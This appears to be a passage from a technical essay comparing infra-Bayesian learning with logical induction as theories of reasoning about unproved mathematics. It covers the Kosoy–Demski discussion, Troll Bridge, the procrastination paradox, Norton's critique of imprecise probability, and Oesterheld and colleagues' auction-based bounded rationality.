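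Kosoy most wants a higher-order version of the logic, in which one can make statements about statements. This version can't be restricted to finite spaces, because even for a single coin there are infinitely many convex sets of contributions, and a higher-order sentence can be about all of them. The LessWrong user harfe and co-authors looked for semantics in which every operation would work, but didn't find any. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a simpler first-order version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing an agent's environment.

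Deciding whether a set of sentences in ordinary propositional logic is consistent is NP-hard. Kosoy conjectures that this takes only polynomial time if each sentence stands for an "affine" set, one that contains every distribution on the line through any two of its members. As evidence, Kosoy gives a candidate algorithm for a related logic in which sentences stand for subspaces of a vector space. The algorithm assigns each sentence a number between 0 and 1, its relative dimension, and checks whether these numbers can satisfy certain linear equations and inequalities.

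Such a test would accept some theories that ordinary logic rejects. Suppose that any two of three sentences contradict each other and together cover every possibility. In ordinary logic, exactly one sentence in each pair would have to be true, which is impossible for three sentences. But three different lines through the origin of a plane satisfy these conditions, because any two of them meet only at the origin and together span the plane. The algorithm gives each line the number 1/2. The sentences about 40%, 50% and 60% heads also satisfy the conditions if they stand for affine sets. Program outputs obey ordinary logic, so a fast test of this kind could overlook real contradictions among claims about them.

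### Will the program output 1?

Suppose a program P outputs 0 or 1 and takes 2^n steps on input n. A reasoner has run P on inputs 1 to 30, which took about two billion steps in total, and 27 of the outputs were 1. It now has to predict P's output on input 100, which would take about 10^30 steps to compute.

A logical inductor learns frequencies through traders that profit when its prices are wrong. If 90% of P's outputs are 1 in the long run and no efficient method predicts which, Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on pseudorandom sentences implies that the price of "P outputs 1 on input n" on day n converges to 90 cents. The theorem doesn't constrain the price on any particular day, such as day 100.

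An agent with a computer can learn how often P outputs 1 if its hypotheses include frequencies. Suppose 27 of 30 runs output 1. If the agent initially treats all fixed frequencies as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives the next output a (27 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 87.5%, chance of being 1. If it instead holds the hypothesis that each output has a chance between 80% and 95% of being 1, a ticket that pays a dollar for a 1 has a lower expectation of 80 cents. But neither hypothesis is true, because P's outputs are fixed, and the regret bounds require a true hypothesis. Incomplete models have the same problem with the digits of π.

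As in the urn example, the infra-Bayesian update can also make the answer depend on what the agent wants. If one of the agent's hypotheses is total ignorance about P, the weight this hypothesis keeps after each run depends on the reward the agent would have received if the output had been different.

In physicalism, the outputs of P on inputs 1 to 100 form 2^100 possible tables. The 30 runs rule out all but 2^70 of them, and half of those have a 1 for input 100. If the agent has total Knightian uncertainty over the tables, the probability that the output is 1 still ranges from 0 to 1. Only the prior over hypotheses can narrow this range, and Kosoy and Appel haven't specified that prior. In infra-Bayesian logic, the 30 results are 30 axioms, which also leave the output for input 100 undetermined unless another axiom connects the inputs.

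| | What represents the uncertainty | What changes it | Where a frequency comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | one price for each sentence | theorems and trading | traders that profit from wrong prices |
| Turing reinforcement learning | weighted hypotheses about outputs and observations | running programs and observing the world | hypotheses in the prior, tested by running programs |
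| Physicalism | a set of contributions over tables and physical states | facts that rule out tables | the prior over hypotheses |
| Infra-Bayesian logic | a set of distributions for each sentence | new axioms | an axiom that states it |

Suppose P outputs 1 on every input. By provability induction, a logical inductor's price on day n for "P outputs 1 on input n" converges to $1 as n grows, even though proving this by running P takes 2^n steps. None of the three proposals, as Kosoy first set them out, includes a comparable theorem.

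A weaker result is easy to get for an agent with a computer. If the agent assigns a prior probability of one in a thousand to "P always outputs 1" and the rest to "P's outputs are like fair coin tosses", then 20 runs that all output 1 raise the odds to about 1,050 to 1 for the true hypothesis. Provability induction gives no such count of the runs needed. But this result covers only one rule and one rival. The hypothesis that P outputs 1 up to input 30 and 0 afterwards fits the first 30 runs just as well, so only the prior can favour one over the other. Provability induction covers every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list, without anyone having to put the right rule into a prior first.

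## Whether the difficulty is solved or moved

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn a mathematical pattern only if someone has put a suitable hypothesis into its prior. A sceptic can use this to argue that the theory only moves the difficulty of logical uncertainty to another place:

- Every guarantee for an infra-Bayesian learner assumes that some set in a chosen class is true.
- The guarantee is useful only if the class contains a true set narrow enough to favour good actions, and is also small enough for a computer to handle.
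- To act well, the learner has to search the class for such a set, and then search for a good policy under it.
- The result of a search follows from facts the learner already has, so not knowing the result is a case of logical uncertainty.

If all of this is right, uncertainty about mathematics comes back in the choice of the class and in the search. Demski raised the point about search with Kosoy in the discussion of his essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which is about how to base decisions on logical induction.

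### Is a true set easier to supply than a true distribution?

Kosoy doesn't dispute that the guarantees depend on a class, but argues that a true set is much easier to supply than a true distribution. The set only has to capture some regularity of the world, so the world itself can be uncomputable.

Frequentists define the probability of heads as the limit of the proportion of heads, but some sequences have no such limit. Kosoy has also suggested a set of probabilities for these sequences, made up of all the values that the proportion keeps coming back to and everything between them. In the sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the proportion of heads is close to 2/3 after each long run of heads and close to 1/3 after each long run of tails. The set therefore contains every probability from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone who pays 30 cents before every flip for a ticket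 worth a dollar on heads will make at least about 3 cents per ticket in the long run, even without noticing the doubling rule.

This helps less in mathematics, because many of the patterns a mathematician would like to use are rough tendencies in single cases. A program's outputs are fixed, like the digits of π, so exact rules and averages over long blocks can be true of them, but a chance between 80% and 95% for each output cannot.

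Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out another drawback of relying on a hypothesis class. It describes infra-Bayesian learning as a "one-winner" system, in which the most useful hypothesis ends up with all the weight. A logical inductor instead learns every partial model that applies.

Suppose a slow program outputs a number from 1 to 6 on each input, and a learner gets a reward of 1 for naming the number in advance. One quick test always shows whether the number is odd or even. Another always shows which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains it. A learner who knows only one of these tests can guess at random among the numbers that remain.

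| What the hypothesis includes | Numbers left | Best guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| the odd-or-even test works | 3 | 1/3 |
| the pair test works | 2 | 1/2 |
| both tests work | 1 | 1 |

If the class contains a hypothesis for each test but none that combines the tests, the benchmark is only 1/2. A logical inductor's price for the right number still converges to $1, because an efficient program can run both tests and list the correct claims. One can add the combination to the class, but 20 tests have about a million combinations, and Appel and Kosoy's market would need a bettor for each.

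Demski leaves open how far this advantage of logical induction carries over to decisions. An infra-Bayesian learner whose hypothesis class is learnable eventually does about as well as an agent that assumed a true partial model from the start. Demski says that logical induction has no corresponding result, and that one might be possible but would face serious obstacles.

### Norton's objection

In his draft chapter *Why Not Bayes*, the philosopher of science John Norton gives a more general reason why no class can be suitable everywhere. A rule of inductive inference has to exclude some possibilities that logic allows, since otherwise it would support no conclusions beyond deduction. It therefore works only where those possibilities do not in fact occur. When someone finds a case that ordinary probability handles badly, defenders of imprecise probability weaken the rules, for instance by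 replacing one distribution with a set. Norton thinks this disguises the limits of probabilistic reasoning and offers only "a temporary respite". Each weakened theory covers more cases but excludes less, and a theory that excluded only contradictions would no longer be inductive.

Norton's main example is complete ignorance. If you know nothing about a claim, you have no reason to support it more than its negation. The same is true however you divide up the possibilities, so every claim that is neither certainly true nor certainly false gets the same support, which Norton calls I. For a digit you know nothing about, "it is a 7", "it is not a 7" and "it is a 7 or an 8" would all get I. Probabilities cannot do this because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. Norton considers a set of distributions a clumsy substitute. The set gives each claim every value from 0 to 1, and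 each distribution in it still favours some claims over their negations. Norton notes that the philosopher Benétreau-Dupin disagrees.

The endpoint Norton describes does exist, since the set of all distributions over plausible worlds excludes only what proofs exclude, and a reasoner who uses it learns nothing from experience. But Norton argues against the claim that one calculus works everywhere, and each infra-Bayesian theorem covers only a stated class. Norton also accepts that weaker facts can justify a set of distributions where stronger facts would justify a single one, and does not object to Peter Walley's use of the interval from 0 to 1 for complete ignorance. This position allows for sets that are true and still informative. Some of Norton's harder cases, such as outcomes to which no probability measure applies, do not arise for finite tables of program outputs. The objection is stronger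 against a prior over mathematical hypotheses, because nobody has said which facts about mathematics would justify one.

### Is there a class that is both rich and feasible?

Demski asked Kosoy how a guarantee could hold in practice, given that the abstract theory ignores limits on computation. Kosoy hopes for feasible algorithms with regret bounds for some sufficiently rich class of hypotheses. When they discussed this in 2021, such algorithms existed only for poor classes, such as environments with a small number of states, even for ordinary Bayesian learners. At the other extreme, Kosoy said that such algorithms can be ruled out for the class of all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit.

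Kosoy expects to find a useful class in between, and cites the success of deep learning as evidence. Fairly simple methods that assume little about the subject solve a wide range of problems. Kosoy thinks the simplest explanation is that some class is small enough to search and rich enough to describe much of the world, but could only speculate about what that class looks like.

The success of neural networks is a reasonable argument that feasible learning is possible, but it is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism. Neural networks do not come with regret bounds, and their success doesn't show that the hypothesis class behind it consists of sets of distributions. The results up to October 2026 cover a small part of the gap. One linear class has an efficient learner, and several slightly larger classes are NP-hard.

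### Search

Much of machine learning is a search for a good model, and Demski worries that an approximate search may lose the guarantee that an exact one would have. A rough calculation supports this. The bound on an agent's regret under a hypothesis is the agent's prior-weighted average regret divided by the hypothesis's prior weight, and dividing by the weight magnifies any error in the search. If the search stops at a policy whose prior-weighted average reward is 0.05 per round below the best, the bound for a hypothesis with a weight of 1% rises by 5 per round, which makes it useless because rewards are at most 1. An agent with many hypotheses gives most of them far less than 1%.

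Some results on efficient learning assume that the learner already has a way to find the best hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak describe work on "smoothed" adversaries, which can't make any outcome more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under a reference distribution. A learner can learn efficiently against them if it has an optimization oracle, which finds the best hypothesis in the class. The learner also knows the adversary's credal set from the start, whereas a learner in a robust bandit problem has to discover it.

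A defender of infra-Bayesianism can reply that other approaches also face hard searches. Exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for most rich hypothesis classes, and the known algorithm for logical induction checks exponentially many truth assignments. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. The reply works well against someone who prefers logical induction because infra-Bayesian learning is hard to compute. It doesn't answer the original argument, which is only that the difficulty has moved.

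Logical induction has one advantage here. A logical inductor assigns a probability to the sentence "This search will find a solution among the first million candidates" while the search is still running. The infra-Bayesian learners with proven regret bounds have no beliefs about their own unfinished calculations. An agent that treats a computer as part of its environment could have such beliefs, but nobody has proved a regret bound for such an agent.

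### Exploitation or regret

Demski and Kosoy also disagree about what a theory of rational belief should guarantee. Logical induction requires that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner's prices. Kosoy asked why this should matter if no one can make those trades in the reasoner's environment. In Kosoy's view, beliefs exist to serve decisions, so a standard for beliefs should follow from a standard for decisions, such as low regret.

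Suppose a reasoner forever assigns probability 1/2 to every sentence about some obscure program, although an efficient trader could predict them all. The reasoner isn't a logical inductor, but its regret can still be zero if the program doesn't affect its rewards.

Demski accepted that this was a weakness of the criterion, but replied that thinking about exploitation has led to many properties that people want for other reasons. Norton has a different objection, which is that betting arguments require a person to quote a single price for each claim and so assume from the start that a belief is a number.

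Kosoy's standard seems right for an agent with a known reward. It is less suitable for a mathematician who wants to know how likely Goldbach's conjecture is to be true, since an agent can have low regret while holding absurd opinions about every conjecture that doesn't affect its rewards.

### Beliefs that change without new evidence

Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, the view that Demski defends, denies that learning something for certain is the only good reason to change one's beliefs. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains when Jeffrey thought an ordinary Bayesian update on E was appropriate. E must have become certain, and beliefs conditional on E must have stayed the same:

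P_new(A | E) = P_old(A | E).

This second requirement is called rigidity, and mathematical reasoning can violate it. In the example of the lamp that follows a slow program, after ten matches with a quick program, the probability that the lamp lights given that the quick program outputs 1 rose from 55% to 99.6%.

Kosoy treats this as an ordinary update on what the agent's computer showed. Demski asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent with a computer could always imitate a reasoner whose beliefs change in this way, by observing what the reasoner computes. Kosoy was fairly sure that it could, but both saw that this might take a lot of data and computation. An agent that treated whole reasoners as black boxes would need too much of both, so Kosoy suggested using programs as components of hypotheses whose other parts are explicit. If Kosoy is right, the disagreement about radical probabilism is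 mostly about how much data and computation an agent needs.

### Troll Bridge

Another reason to continue with logical induction, according to Demski's essay, is that infra-Bayesian agents don't "respect logic". In Demski's sense, an agent respects logic if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and probability 0 to whatever it has refuted, at least when the proofs are short. The test case is a problem that Demski describes in *Troll Bridge* and credits to Sam Eisenstat.

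An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. The agent compares the expected rewards conditional on each action. This requires every action to have a probability above zero, so the agent also follows a "chicken rule" and immediately takes any action it becomes certain it won't take. The troll counts the chicken rule as a bad reason.

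The argument uses Löb's theorem. If a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable. Then the agent is certain that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It can't have done so for the expected reward, because −10 is less than 0, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
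3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, which makes X true.
4. This proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent now expects −10 from crossing, so it stays where it is. Yet if it had expected a good result and crossed for that reason, the troll would have let it pass. The agent would refuse even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large benefit.

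An agent that acts on a logical inductor's conditional probabilities and meets the bridge every day has the same problem. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each day, until it finds the proof and stops.

One reader thought the reasoning was sane, at least for an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea. Such a proof would show that the agent's own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski replied with an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out a move's consequences before judging whether the move is insane. A player who starts by assuming that a move is insane might avoid a good one only because avoiding it makes it look insane.

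Kosoy asked for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't respect logic. Demski had none, and thought it quite plausible that such agents would handle Troll Bridge well by discarding the hypotheses that fail there. The troll can interfere with an ordinary reinforcement learner by blowing up the bridge whenever the learner crosses to experiment. But a learner that expects crossing to be good from the start will cross, receive a reward of 10 and keep crossing. Demski objected that this success wouldn't explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like.

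The agents that learn from rewards make better decisions in Troll Bridge. But because they aren't bound by proofs, they may be slow to use them, and a proof is the best evidence there is about a mathematical claim. Demski would like an agent that decides well in Troll Bridge and also makes good use of proofs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes an agent with separate estimates of what each action would lead to. These estimates should come to agree with the agent's conditional probabilities in real situations, but a proof like the one above should not be able to change them. Demski hadn't constructed such an agent when the essay appeared.

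### Goals that only the limit can settle

Suppose an agent cares only that somebody presses a button eventually. Each day it can press the button or leave the task to its future self. It reasons that its future self has the same goal and will press the button, so there is no need to press it today. As *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes, the same reasoning applies every day, so the agent always trusts a later version of itself and nobody ever presses the button.

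Demski argues that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press the button. Suppose the agent never pressed it. No proof could refute the true statement "nobody ever presses the button", so by Non-Dogmatism the statement's limiting price would be above zero, say 5 cents. Waiting would then be worth about 95 cents in the limit. Pressing the button today guarantees success, so the value of pressing should approach a dollar, and the agent would eventually prefer to press.

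Kosoy wanted to see a rigorous theorem, and the sketch has a gap. If the agent never presses the button, the price of "I press it today" tends to zero. The agent has to divide by that price to find the value of pressing, and the result is unreliable when the price is near zero.

The paradox disappears when the number of rounds is fixed, because waiting on the last day means failure and the agent can reason backwards from that day. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds cover finite numbers of rounds, so their benchmarks never include a goal that refers to an unlimited future. Kosoy is sceptical of such goals and would accept a theory of rationality that excluded some of them. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* also describes the paradox as hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely.

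Demski thinks that human values may be the endpoint of philosophical reflection. A program might approach that endpoint as a logical inductor's prices approach their limits, without being able to determine that it had arrived. Kosoy found it just as easy to imagine that human values are more or less fixed, and gave arguments about human nature less weight than arguments about rational agents in general.

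Kosoy would be convinced by a theory that kept every good property of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more general goals. Demski agreed that logical induction is not that theory, but suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, perhaps based on a market with separate buying and selling prices. Something would still have to keep those two prices close together. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 learner combines the ideas differently, using a betting market to make forecasts and a worst-case benchmark for rewards, but its bettors bet on observations, not theorems.

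### Decisions without credal sets

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose an alternative that assumes neither logical omniscience nor realizability and doesn't use credal sets. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite list of options, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational relative to a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

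- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payment or receive the 2^t-th binary digit of π as its payment. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The hypothesis "take the sure payment" always earns what it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. If the agent can't predict the digits, the hypothesis "take the digit" with a promise of 0.49 earns more than it promises on average, so the agent can reject that only finitely often as well. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is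 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. To avoid overestimating, the agent has to earn 0.55 on average. Always taking the digit earns 0.5 and always taking the sure payment earns 0.45, so the agent must learn to take the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but never more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. All hypotheses also get small allowances, so that each can eventually bid enough to be tested again. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than the limit. The extra time is necessary because, except in trivial cases, no agent that is rational relative to all hypotheses within the limit can itself run within the limit.

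This agent can also reach the infra-Bayesian benchmark in a bandit problem. Suppose the true credal set guarantees an average reward of 0.6 for arm B. The hypothesis "play B", with a promise of 0.59, will earn more than it promises in the long run, so the agent must eventually average at least 0.59. The agent doesn't need to represent the credal set, only one number that follows from it.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard of rationality. Suppose that option a pays 0.5, and option b pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always chooses a gets the most that a fixed choice can get. But b would have paid 1 every time, so the agent's regret is 0.5 per round. This is a good objection to regret measured in hindsight, but it doesn't affect the infra-Bayesian benchmark, because b guarantees nothing to an agent that chooses it.

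Oesterheld and colleagues' standard of rationality can be too lenient in games. Two agents that meet it can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and neither needs a hypothesis that describes the other. But the theorem guarantees each player only what it could secure with a single fixed move. In matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, that guarantee is 0. A player could win about 10% of the rounds forever and still count as rational, although it would win half of them by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

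The guarantees also hold only in the limit. In one example scheme from the paper, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose that the first hypothesis always bids 0.3 and earns the reward it promises, and that the 1,000th could earn 0.6. The 1,000th cannot win an auction until its allowances add up to 0.3, which takes about 10^130,000 rounds. With allowances that shrink as 1/√n, it takes about 22 billion rounds, but the agent may overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

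So an agent doesn't need credal sets to make good decisions about unproved mathematics in the limit. It still needs a class of hypotheses and a way to search it, which here is the auction. A credal set adds a way to generalise. In Kosoy's traffic-light example, a learner that has measured the traffic under a few settings can calculate what an untried setting guarantees. The agent using the auction learns about a recommendation only by following it, and considers only the current round's reward. The regret bounds of about √T for infinitely many arms require evidence about one arm to apply to the others. For mathematics, a credal set would have to connect the outputs of different programs in a similar way, and nobody has yet proved a regret bound for a class of such sets.
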